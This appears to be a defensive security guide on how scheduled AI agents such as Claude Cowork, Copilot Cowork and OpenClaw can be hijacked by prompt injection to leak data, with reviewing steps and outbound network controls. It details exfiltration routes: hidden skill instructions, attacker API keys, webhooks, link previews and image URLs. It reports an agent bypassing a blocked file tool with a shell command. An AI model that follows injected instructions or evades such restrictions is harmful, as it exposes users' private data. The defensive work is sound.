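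| A webhook | Nothing in their own chat | A request to the webhook's host, which may be a familiar service | Whoever can read the channel or page behind it |
| A link preview or embedded image | A message with an ordinary-looking link or picture | For a Slack preview, only traffic to Slack | The owner of the linked site, and anyone who can read the message |

In a cloud session, the customer's network monitoring would record little of the theft, because the agent runs outside the customer's network, as Anthropic notes of Cowork, and the files would be sent out from Anthropic's side. The monitoring can show the desktop app exchanging data with Anthropic, but the app also does this during legitimate work.

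### An unfamiliar server

The simplest method is to send the file to a computer that the attacker controls, as Zenity's researchers did with OpenClaw. This is the method that network monitoring is most likely to detect, because the destination is new. Detection is less likely if the monitoring relies on a list of known bad addresses. Unit 42 found that one server from the early ClawHub attacks was still in use more than three months after its public exposure, so a blocklist would have caught it. But skills published in May used a server that had not appeared in the earlier reports, which the blocklist would have missed.

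Models will send credentials to an unknown server if the request looks like routine work. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

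Anthropic explains that its safeguards compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. The same reasoning applies when an attacker changes a scheduled task's saved instruction, because the model receives the altered text as its owner's request. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result measures that prompt's reliability, not a general rate.

An agent can also leak data with a tool that only reads web pages. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the page-fetching tool in Claude's chat product (*45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*). Anthropic had stopped the tool from opening addresses that the model made up, since the model could put private data in them. But the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to find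 its user's profile by spelling out the name. Each page visit added a letter of the name to the site's log. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer.

Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The method is too slow for a contract, but a password is short.

### A trusted service and the attacker's own account

PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. At the time, Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and blocked that machine from most of the internet. The machine could still reach a few exceptions, including Anthropic's API, which software uses to access the company's models.

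In the demonstration, the user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill. The file contains instructions hidden in one-point white type on a white background. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Claude follows these instructions and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage. It uses a key the attacker put in the hidden text, so the file goes to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork does not request approval at any point.

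The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The user could have seen the upload by expanding the "Running command" line in Cowork. A network monitor would have shown traffic to Anthropic, which every Cowork session produces.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route after reading a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor published no success rate for either model.

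According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic accepted the risk and began work on an update to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

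Anthropic described the finished fix in May. The original filter checked only where a request was going, and Anthropic's API was a permitted destination. A second filter inside the virtual machine now also checks whose key a request carries, and allows the request only if it uses the session token that Cowork issued to that machine. The check has to happen there because a request looks like any other customer's once it reaches Anthropic's servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) gave the same account in July.

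The attack as PromptArmor ran it should therefore fail today, though the evidence is Anthropic's own description, which covers code running in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork's scheduled tasks now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and Anthropic's post doesn't cover the equivalent check there.

The fix also doesn't cover other trusted services. In January 2026, Willison described how an injected email made Superhuman's mail assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed the assistant to load images from Google's documents domain, and a form on that domain will save data that arrives in an image request. Superhuman fixed the problem, but attackers could do the same with any permitted site where strangers can open accounts and store data.

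Companies often run endpoint detection software to monitor the programs and files on each computer. Anthropic acknowledges that Cowork's virtual machine, which isolated Claude, also prevented this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

### A message through the user's own connector

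An agent with a Slack connector can post stolen text under its owner's name without contacting any new service. Anthropic warns that once an injection steers an agent into such an action, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The channel determines who can read the posted text.

In the company's own workspace, only members of a private channel can read its messages. Everyone in the workspace can read a public channel, even if they never joined that channel, as Slack confirmed to PromptArmor in 2024. If the nightly summary posted the project budget in a public channel, anyone in the company could find it by searching. An outside thief couldn't, unless they had an account in the workspace or a helper who did. A message in an internal channel, by itself, therefore mostly exposes data to insiders and people using stolen accounts.

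A shared channel, which Slack calls Slack Connect, joins the workspaces of two or more organisations, and members at each organisation can read a message as soon as it arrives. According to Slack's developer documentation, the same channel can be private in one workspace and public in another, and can have a different name in each. A channel that looks small and private to the project manager may therefore be open to everybody at the client's company.

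Slack lets the company delete the message it sent, but the partner may already have a copy. According to Slack's help pages, all the organisations in a shared channel can read its contents through the Discovery API. Salesforce, which owns Slack, describes a note above the message field that warns users when they are writing to people from other organisations, but nobody is there to read it when a scheduled task posts the message.

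If the message goes to a workspace that belongs to the attacker, the victim company's administrators cannot see or delete it. The user's own connector would not normally reach such a workspace, so the attacker needs to add a chat connection, as Zenity did with Telegram, or use a webhook.

### A webhook

A webhook is a web address that accepts posted data, for example to put a message in a chat channel. The agent needs only the address, not an account or a connector. An attacker can create a webhook for a channel in their own Slack workspace and put the address in an injection. If the agent posts data to it, the company's network records a request to Slack, which its staff use all day, and nothing appears in the company's workspace.

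Attackers can also send stolen data out through Telegram's bot API. Unit 42 reports that a group of ClawHub skills used it in early 2026 to send out people's cryptocurrency private keys. The traffic went to Telegram, so a defender who searched only for the attackers' known servers would have missed it.

Webhook.site displays whatever people post to it, which is useful for testing software. When PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in November 2025, webhook.site was on the default list of permitted sites for the tool's browser. Willison recounts how a web page with hidden instructions made the agent collect Amazon cloud keys and send them to webhook.site. Antigravity's file-reading tool refused to open the file that held the keys because the project's settings excluded it, so the agent read the file with a shell command. Restricting one tool gives little protection if the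 agent has another that can do the same job.

OpenClaw's scheduler can also send a job's finished result to a webhook by itself. An attacker who could change the webhook address would need no injection at run time. The agent would process its usual files, and the scheduler would send the report to the attacker. The evidence would be the changed address in the job's settings, and the owner might notice that the report had stopped arriving.

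### Link previews and embedded images

A web address can carry data. If an agent adds a password to the end of a link to an attacker's site, the site's server receives the password as soon as anything opens the link, and the attacker can read it in the server's log.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a 2024 attack that required the user to click a link. The assistant answered questions using a workspace's messages. The attacker, who needed an account in the same workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. When a user asked the assistant for an access key stored in a private channel, it drew on both messages and replied with a false error and a link to log in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the user's private channel as its source, so it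 did not direct the user to the attacker's message.

Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that public channels were meant to be searchable. It deployed a patch on 20 August 2024, the day PromptArmor's findings became public, and Slack (2024) reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack's assistant could only answer questions, but today's agents can read local files and post messages by themselves, so data can leave without a user clicking anything.

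Chat services open links automatically to show a preview with a title and picture. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what it leads to, and Slack creates previews by default for messages from apps and webhooks as well as people. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that an attacker therefore doesn't need anyone to click the link. Data in a link's address leaves when the message arrives, even if nobody reads the message.

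Even if only the project manager can read a message in the internal Slack channel, the link preview may still deliver its contents to an outsider. Slack's own robots make the outside request, so the company's network has no record of it. The message remains in the channel, where a colleague would see an ordinary link with a rather long address.

The 2025 *Security Advisory* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, demonstrates the whole route from a local file to an outsider. A developer asks Claude Code to analyse a source file that contains invisible instructions. The agent then reads a local file of secrets and posts a link containing them to Slack through Anthropic's Slack connector. The connector did not turn link previews off, so Slack requested the link to build a preview, which sent the secrets to the attacker's server.

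Slack now advises developers to consider disabling link previews for messages written by a language model, which they can do for each message. PromptArmor found OpenClaw exposed when used through Telegram with default settings, and recommended a setting that turns previews off. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, among other platforms at risk.

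In practice, a link's length limits how much data it can carry. It has room for a password or a short summary, but not for a folder of contracts.

### Microsoft Copilot Cowork

In a May 2026 test of Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for its office products, PromptArmor got around the length limit by sending out links to the files instead of their contents (*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Copilot Cowork can obtain a download link that anyone who has it can use without logging in, and the link is short enough to fit inside another web address.

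The attack began with a skill file of 81 lines, five of them malicious. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent loaded the skill. The malicious lines described a supposed service that would create document previews for the recap. To use it, the agent obtained download links for the user's recent files and put them into the addresses of images on the attacker's site. It then sent the recap to the user in Teams. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

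According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user running it, and that users have no setting to change this. PromptArmor gives no reason from Microsoft, but the exception probably exists because a message to oneself seems to reveal nothing to anyone else. That is true of plain text, but a message with externally hosted images contacts outside servers when anyone opens it, including the user.

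The attack succeeded in all five trials, but an attack with a true success rate of only 55 per cent would still do that about one time in twenty. The result also covers only one carefully made injection. That injection worked reliably, and PromptArmor found that the exact wording of the user's request made no difference as long as the agent loaded the skill.

PromptArmor first let the product choose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 alone. In the second run, Opus 4.7, the stronger model, also took every document from the user's other Copilot Cowork sessions that week.

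PromptArmor described this as a risk in the product's design and published it to warn users. It reports no reply from Microsoft on the finding. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, Microsoft did fix a separate flaw that let attackers bypass Copilot Cowork's sandbox. PromptArmor reported that flaw in June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had been mitigated.

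### What a schedule would change

In both Cowork demonstrations, a person typed the request instead of scheduling it, and could have watched the agent work. PromptArmor notes, however, that a Copilot Cowork user would be likely to schedule a weekly recap.

Running the agent on a schedule would remove the user's chance to notice the theft. That chance was better in Claude Cowork, where a user who expanded the right line could have seen the upload, though probably too late to stop it. In Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor could not see the message's malicious contents even after clicking on the Teams action. Neither product asked for approval, but asking might not have helped much, since users accepted about 93 per cent of permission requests in Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code.

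Running the task repeatedly would probably make a bigger difference. The Copilot Cowork attack took recently edited documents, so a weekly task would leak a new set each week. Even at a success rate of 55 per cent, it would leak files in about seven of the thirteen weeks in a quarter. The Claude Cowork attack took the largest file in the folder, so a nightly task would send the same file until a larger one appeared. An attacker who expected the task to run on a schedule would choose a different rule, such as taking files changed since the previous day.

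Slack's previews would also let the data leave sooner. In the Copilot Cowork attack, nothing leaves until the user opens the message. If the task ran at night, the data would not leave until morning, and a defender who found the message before then could delete it unopened. In Slack, if an injection put a link containing a password into the project manager's nightly summary, Slack's servers would open the link soon after the 1 a.m. run, hours before the team read the summary at breakfast.

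## Reviewing a scheduled task before it runs

Before the first run, the owner of a scheduled task decides most of what it can do. Levi points out that the task's instruction, tools, accounts, sources and timetable are all settings, so a defender can study them in advance. The settings show which mailbox the task will read, but not which messages the mailbox will contain on a given night.

### Step 1: List every scheduled agent

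Asking colleagues what they have scheduled is not enough, and no other single source lists every scheduled task either. Levi expects a hand-kept list to be out of date within the week, and recommends software that keeps collecting the scheduled tasks.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's page of scheduled tasks, opened from each user's account | That user's tasks, with their settings and past runs | Colleagues' tasks, and jobs that an operating system starts |
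| Claude's task folders on each computer | The name and saved instruction of each local task | The schedule, the working folder, and whether the task is switched on |
| Cron, launchd and Task Scheduler on each machine | Jobs that the operating system starts | Cloud tasks, and schedules inside an agent or desktop app |
| The agent's own scheduler, as in OpenClaw | Its timed jobs and regular background checks | Everything outside that agent |
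| Open Claude Code sessions | Loops and reminders set in each session | Everything outside those sessions |
| The company's central record of agent sessions | Tasks that have already run | Tasks waiting for their first run |

Claude Code's cloud tasks belong to individual accounts and are not shared with teammates, so an administrator's own task page shows little of what the rest of the company has scheduled. According to Anthropic, an owner on a Team or Enterprise plan can turn these tasks off for everyone, which also stops existing ones. This is a crude way to find out which tasks people depend on, but it does stop the tasks nobody reported.

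The Claude desktop app stores each local task's instruction in a file in the user's home folder. Deleting the task leaves the file behind, so a search of the disk will also find files for tasks that no longer run. According to Anthropic, any edit to the file takes effect on the next run. A reviewer should therefore read the file rather than rely on the owner's description of the task.

OpenClaw's heartbeat, a regular background check, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist. If the agent replies that nothing needs attention, the software hides the reply, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The heartbeat uses OpenClaw's internal scheduler, so a machine running OpenClaw can have scheduled agent tasks even if its cron file is empty. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a loop in a background session can keep running after the user detaches from the session. Reviewers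 should also list operating-system jobs that don't start an agent, like the one in Zenity's demonstration.

An older inventory may list the wrong location for a Cowork task. Anthropic now automatically moves tasks that users created on their computers to the cloud, except in organisations that have not turned on cloud sessions.

Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, recommends auditing existing tasks because an earlier injection may have created one of them. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), updated in September, reports that Anthropic's Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve their members' sessions, now covers Cowork, though the audit log still does not. Borah's statement in July that the API excluded Cowork is therefore out of date.

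### Step 2: Record what each task can do

For each task, the reviewer writes down its inputs, the files it can read, whose identity it uses, what it may do, where it can send data, how often it runs, who owns it and when it ends.

These entries should describe what the settings allow, which may be much more than the saved instruction requests. For example, an instruction to post only to the project channel does not enforce that limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents like OpenClaw, where only the model applies the security advice in the instruction files, so later text can override it.

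Inputs include everything an outsider could have written and any place the task gets instructions from. If the task follows a checklist on a wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki can change what the task does, as Levi observes. The trigger may also be an input, since anyone with the access token for a Claude cloud task's web address can start the task and send text with the request. Claude Code labels this text as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved instruction overrides this, so the reviewer should check the saved instruction for such an override.

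A connector can normally access whatever its user can. But Anthropic warns that a custom connector with a shared login can access whatever that login can. The reviewer therefore needs to record both the user and the login.

The list of permitted actions needs an entry for each tool. Slack lists tools for searching private channels, sending a message to any type of conversation, scheduling a message, uploading files and creating channels. One permission covers both sending and scheduling, and none of the permissions listed for these tools is limited to one named channel. A cloud task's settings may not show every connector, because if the task uses a single code repository, a configuration file in that repository can add another tool server.

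Destinations are all the chats, mail addresses and websites that these tools can reach, subject to any outbound controls.

The reviewer has to record the end date in their own list, because Levi found no scheduler in August 2026 that offered an expiry or review date. When the date passes or the task's owner leaves, Levi would shut the task down by default instead of finding it a new owner.

### Step 3: Rank tasks by their worst combination

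Suppose a reviewer scores two tasks for risk, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The first is a weekly digest of client email and files. The second, set up by someone who has since left, is an hourly report on an internal database that nobody outside the company can write to.

| | Weekly client digest | Forgotten hourly report |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | 3 | 1 |
| Private data | 3 | 3 |
| Ways to send data out | 3 | 2 |
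| Frequency | 1 | 3 |
| Owner | 1 | 3 |
| End date | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **2.5** |
| **Lowest of the first three** | **3** | **1** |

A single email could take over the digest, while a planted instruction has no obvious way into the forgotten report. Yet the report ranks as more urgent by average. The digest's careful owner and weekly schedule lower its average without removing anything a thief needs.

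Levi advises ranking tasks by the worst combination, which for data theft is Willison's three conditions. A thief needs all three, so the lowest of their scores is a better guide than the average. Reviewers can rank tasks by that score first and use frequency to break ties.

The hourly report's missing owner still matters, because if somebody adds an outside news feed, the report's lowest score rises from 1 to 2 and nobody is responsible for noticing. A task that loads a skill written by a stranger should score 3 for untrusted content, whatever else it reads.

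Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the same idea into a limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so a task that renames private files and reads strangers' documents breaks Meta's rule even if it cannot send anything. A reviewer concerned only with theft can leave that task until later.

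### Step 4: Check what happens when nobody can approve

In a Claude local task, each "always allow" becomes a standing permission, which the owner can see and revoke in a panel on the task's page. The panel does not show everything, because allow rules in the user's general Claude Code settings also apply to scheduled runs. A permission granted for daytime work may therefore still apply at 1 a.m. Some connector tools require a person's answer on every call and offer no "always allow", so any run that uses one will stall.

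Claude Code's cloud tasks can use the write tools of every connector that the owner has not removed. In May 2026, Anthropic described these runs as having no approval prompts. Its current documentation says that a classifier handles most approvals, but that a run can stop and wait for the owner, for example when an action matches an "ask" rule or when the classifier has blocked several actions. The saved instruction does not count as consent for actions during the run, so writing "you may send anything" in it does not approve a message.

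Cowork combines a mode for the whole task with a permission for each connector tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out how they interact:

| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Asks | Refused |
| Auto | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Asks | Refused |
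| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks | Refused |

In Auto mode, "Always allow" is less safe than "Needs approval". Both let a routine action run without a prompt, but "Always allow" also removes the automated check for most tools. Choosing it to keep a task from stalling gains little, because a tool set to "Needs approval" would normally have run anyway.

If a tool is set to "Always ask", a scheduled run may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The owner can make an exception for one task by setting the task to Manual mode and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks. This exception is much narrower than "Always allow", which overrides "Always ask" even if the owner chose it in a chat on their phone. "Always ask" covers only the selected tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information with another tool.

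On Team and Enterprise plans, members cannot set write tools to "always allow" in Cowork unless an owner turns the option on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Read-only tools are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only, and most custom connectors do not. An overnight task that only reads a company database may therefore stall waiting for approval, which gives the owner a reason to relax the setting for everyone.

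### A stalled task or a standing permission

Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends keeping the default approvals in the company's own agent for overnight tasks, because a stall is "safer than auto-approving a runaway agent". It also suggests running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs do not stall. An owner who follows both recommendations still gives the task standing permissions.

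If the summary stalls one night, the team misses a morning's update. That is clearly better than letting the task post anywhere, which could expose the contents of a mailbox. But a task that stalls three nights a week is not much use, and its owner will probably either delete it or approve everything.

The owner can avoid this by deciding separately for each tool. The few actions that the task performs every night can have standing permission if a hijacked run could do little harm with them. The owner can block tools the task never needs, or require the agent to ask before using them. Blocking is safer, because users accept most permission requests and can easily approve one from a familiar task without checking it. The advantage of asking is that an unexpected request warns the owner, since a task that writes a nightly summary, for example, has no reason to upload a file.

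*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) proposes approvals that expire and apply to only one task, so permission to read files in one task doesn't carry over to another. Claude's local tasks save approvals separately for each task, but Anthropic describes no expiry date for them, so the owner has to revoke them by hand. Onyx, another agent product, asks the user to select only the apps that a scheduled task must use unattended. This is a better default than including every connector, because the task gets no access to apps the owner forgets about.

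### Step 5: Reduce the riskiest tasks

Anthropic suggests giving Cowork a dedicated working folder, which takes little effort beyond keeping the folder up to date. This protects files outside the folder, but not files inside it or anything the task can reach through a connector.

How well a file-access limit holds depends on the product. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents enforce file restrictions at the same privilege level as they process input, so an attacker who takes over the input processing may also get past the restrictions. They did not test coding agents such as Claude Code, which they consider more tightly controlled. If a task can run commands, a separate operating-system account that cannot open the other files is a firmer limit than a folder setting.

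Levi recommends creating important tasks from purpose-built accounts, because most schedulers cannot give a task its own login. A hijacked run can then take only what that account can access, and its messages no longer appear under a colleague's name. It can still leak whatever the account was set up to read, such as project mail if the task is to summarise it. Somebody also has to set up and maintain the account, and the company may have to pay for it.

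**Read-only connectors.** On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can block a connector's write tools for the whole organisation, and individual users cannot override this. Nobody can then use Claude to send messages through that connector, even while watching it work. Individual users can also block write tools in their own settings, and should do so soon after connecting a service because a new connection starts with full permissions, according to makandra's short set-up guide, *Claude*.

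A read-only Slack connector cannot post stolen text, but it does not stop the agent from sending it elsewhere through a command or a web request. A read-only mail connector still delivers the attacker's email to the agent.

Levi argues for having the agent save a draft that a person then sends, because whoever reads the draft can see what that night's run produced. An owner setting up the task has no hijacked run to notice yet. Speakeasy, a company that catalogues connectors, reports that Slack's official connector has a tool that saves a message to the user's drafts without sending it. Anthropic's directory entry for Slack lists a sending tool but no drafting tool, so the owner should check what their own connector offers.

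Having the agent write a draft instead of sending a message only helps if the owner also blocks the agent's sending tool. Somebody must then read and send the draft every day. A hurried reader may miss a link that contains a password, and Slack would leak the password when it fetches the link to make a preview.

**Splitting reading from sending.** One agent can read the untrusted material while another sends the message. *Twin Agent* (2026) traces this approach to Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern. The reading agent has no tools for acting on the outside world, while the sending agent has them but receives only what the reading agent passes on, never the original email.

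*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a split of this kind with 649 attacks, all of which had succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Dividing the tools between two agents reduced the number of successful attacks to two (0.31 per cent). Passing information in a fixed data format, without dividing the tools, reduced it to 92 (14.18 per cent). With both measures, no attack succeeded.

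Zero successes in 649 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The choice of attacks is a bigger weakness. All of them had beaten a single agent, but that does not make them a good test of two agents. An attacker who knew the work was split between two agents would try to make the reading agent put a harmful value, such as a different channel name, in a valid field.

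*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses noninterference, a strict standard under which nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's data, whatever content the attacker sends. The nightly summary could come close to meeting this standard if the manager fixed the channel in advance and allowed only plain text without links. An injected email could still spoil the summary, but an attacker without access to the channel would learn nothing from it.

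The two agents also need separate sessions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) shows that text an agent reads during a background check can influence the user's later conversation when both use the same session, even if the user never sees the text. Two tasks that share memory probably have the same weakness.

Splitting the work creates two tasks to build, review and maintain. If the destination never changes, the second task can be a short script instead of an AI agent. The script removes any links from the reading agent's text and posts the rest to one fixed channel, so an injection cannot change where the text goes. Someone already in the channel could still steal data posted there, and the reading agent could still send data out itself if it has internet access.

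### The nightly summary before and after

The project manager's summary scores 3 on all of Willison's conditions. The manager decides that the team can wait for a person to send it, and makes these changes:

| | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All new email, and a project folder that may hold outsiders' attachments | A separate mailbox that receives copies of project mail, and the manager's own notes |
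| Readable files | Contracts, the budget, and perhaps a settings file with a password | A notes folder containing none of these |
| Identity | The manager's mail and Slack accounts | A project account for mail, and the manager's account for Slack |
| Permitted actions | Reading mail and posting to Slack, with the other tools never reviewed | Reading mail and notes, and writing a Slack draft, with all other tools and commands blocked |
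| Standing permissions | "Always allow" for reading mail and posting | "Always allow" for reading mail and drafting |
| Destinations | Any Slack conversation the manager can post in, and possibly any email address | The manager's Slack drafts |
| Frequency | 1 a.m. every weekday | 7 a.m. every weekday |
| Owner and end date | Not recorded | The manager, until the project closes |
| Lowest of the three scores | 3 | 1, as long as the blocks hold |

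The email destination is easy to overlook because the manager connected the mailbox only to read messages. Claude's Gmail connector can also send, reply to and forward messages, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. By default, Claude asks the user before doing so, except in Auto mode. The reduced task blocks these tools completely.

The connector gives Claude details about an attachment but not its contents. Claude therefore cannot read a contract that a client emails unless somebody saves it in the notes folder.

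The manager keeps their own Slack account because a draft saved under the project account would not appear in their list of drafts. But blocking the sending tool on their own account also prevents Claude from sending Slack messages for them during the day. If their connector has no drafting tool, the task can save the summary as a file for them to paste into Slack.

Moving the run to 7 a.m. gives an attacker just as many attempts, but the manager will soon be at work and can deal with a stalled run. The summary will no longer mention changes to contracts or the budget. If the manager is ill and nobody else takes over, the team will not get the summary that day.

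Client email can still contain an injection, and the project mailbox is still private. A hijacked run could add one client's prices to a summary that another client will read, or hide them in a link, so the manager has to read each draft and check its links before sending it. A script that removes links would be more reliable than telling the agent to leave them out.

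## Restricting where an agent can send data

The project manager's reduced task relies on Claude to keep its sending tools blocked. An outbound control is a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits which destinations an agent may contact and what it may send. It still works even if an injection has taken over the run.

### Blocking by default

The defender first cuts the agent off from the network, then opens one route out through a proxy. The proxy is a server that checks each request against a list of permitted destinations (an allowlist) and refuses any request to a destination that isn't listed. It therefore blocks an attacker's new server from the first day the server is used.

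The agent must be able to send data only through the proxy. If the proxy's address is just a setting in the agent's software, a hijacked agent that can run commands may ignore it, so the operating system or the network has to block all other traffic, including domain name lookups. A lookup sends the name to whoever runs the domain, so a password placed in front of an attacker's domain name would reach the attacker without any web request. The proxy should do the lookups itself, after checking the name against the list.

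The agent must also be unable to edit the list. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the software that runs its tools to the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what programs may do. In that comparison, a line in an instruction file forbidding uploads is like a request to the untrusted user, while a proxy rule is like a restriction that the kernel enforces.

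Some products already work this way. In Claude Code's local sandbox, commands and any programs they start can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, and customers can add their own rules to that proxy. It asks the user about new domains, but nobody will probably be there to answer when a task runs at 1 a.m., so the task's owner needs to decide beforehand which domains to allow. For Cowork sessions in the cloud, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. Enterprise organisations start with no network access.

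*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a system that blocks outbound requests by default for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. Research agents could reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents could reach Anthropic, Slack's webhook host and Telegram. Separate lists of allowed destinations are more work, but a single company-wide list would let every agent reach any destination that one of them needs. The system also logs blocked requests, which can later trigger an alert.

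### What a firewall can read

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, which limits the rules that a firewall can apply.

| Part of the request | Readable without decrypting it? | Rule it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Yes | Contact only these servers |
| Domain name | Usually | Contact only these sites |
| Amount of data and time sent | Roughly | Send no more than this much per run |
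| Full web address, such as a particular webhook | No | Post only to this webhook |
| Account key or login token | No | Use only the company's account |
| Type of request and its contents | No | Upload no files, or send no card numbers |

Rules based on network addresses are simple but often go wrong. rig-research's *Pitfall* (2026), a short engineering note, describes a team that blocked all outbound traffic by default and then allowed an address range that Anthropic publishes. The rule looked valid but blocked every call to Anthropic's API, and the team withdrew it the same day. The team's requests were going first to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, so the rule had to match Cloudflare's addresses. Allowing those addresses would have restored the calls but could also have allowed traffic to other sites behind Cloudflare.

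Anthropic's *IP addresses* still lists fixed incoming addresses and recommends them for firewall rules. One of the listed ranges lies inside the range the team allowed. Either Anthropic has changed its routing since April or the documentation does not describe every connection. A defender should therefore check where a real request goes before relying on the list.

A list of allowed domain names is easier to maintain than a list of IP addresses, because a site keeps its name when its addresses change. A program normally reveals the name when it opens an encrypted connection or asks the proxy to open one. Checking that name is enough to block most unfamiliar servers, but some relay networks accept a connection opened under one site's name and pass the request inside it to another site.

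To check anything else, the proxy has to decrypt the request. It presents its own certificate, which the company has set its computers to trust. It then reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The proxy therefore handles passwords and private messages in readable form, so it needs careful protection. Some apps also reject the substitute certificate. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps accept only particular certificates, and a company must add its own to the apps on managed devices.

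### Why a permitted domain is not enough

A domain rule controls which company's servers receive the data, but not which of that company's customers can read it. In January's Cowork demonstration, the file went to the attacker's account at Anthropic, a permitted destination.

A new cloud environment in Claude Code has the same weakness on a larger scale. By default, it permits a long list of domains so that the agent can install software. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, the list includes every address under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, as well as Cloudflare's storage domain. Anyone can rent storage from these companies, so a hijacked task that can run commands could probably upload files to an attacker's storage through a permitted domain, unless Anthropic's security proxy recognised the request as malicious.

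The owner can remove the default list by clearing "Allow package managers" and entering the domains the task uses. An administrator cannot do this for everyone, because Anthropic offers no organisation-wide allowlist that applies to members' own environments. An owner can publish a shared environment with a strict list, but a reviewer still has to check that each scheduled task uses it.

Maiti's allowlists have a similar gap. They let the operations agents contact Slack's webhook host and Telegram, where an attacker can create a webhook or a bot within minutes. A list of domains cannot distinguish the attacker's webhook from the company's, so Maiti's claim that an agent cannot reach arbitrary webhook addresses, whatever instructions it receives, is true only of hosts that are not on the list.

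### Checking the account

Anthropic, OpenAI and Slack each let a company restrict which accounts people can reach from its network. The company's proxy adds a header, a labelled line of information, to each request to list the approved organisations or workspaces. The service then blocks access to any others.

| Service | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Organisations, whether the request uses a web login, the desktop app, an API key or a login token | Traffic that does not pass through the company's proxy |
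| ChatGPT | Workspaces on chatgpt.com | OpenAI's instructions apply the header only to that site, and not to its API |
| Slack | Workspaces that people can sign in to | Slack's guide does not mention webhooks |

All three need a proxy that decrypts traffic, and none is available on every plan. For example, according to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the feature is available only to Enterprise plans and organisations that use its developer console.

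Anthropic's version should block the upload in the January attack if it passes through the company's proxy, because the attacker's key belonged to another organisation. Anthropic tells customers to overwrite the header on every request instead of adding it only when it is missing. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could supply its own header naming the attacker's organisation. The restriction does not protect a laptop whose traffic bypasses the proxy. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers the government version of Claude, notes the same limit.

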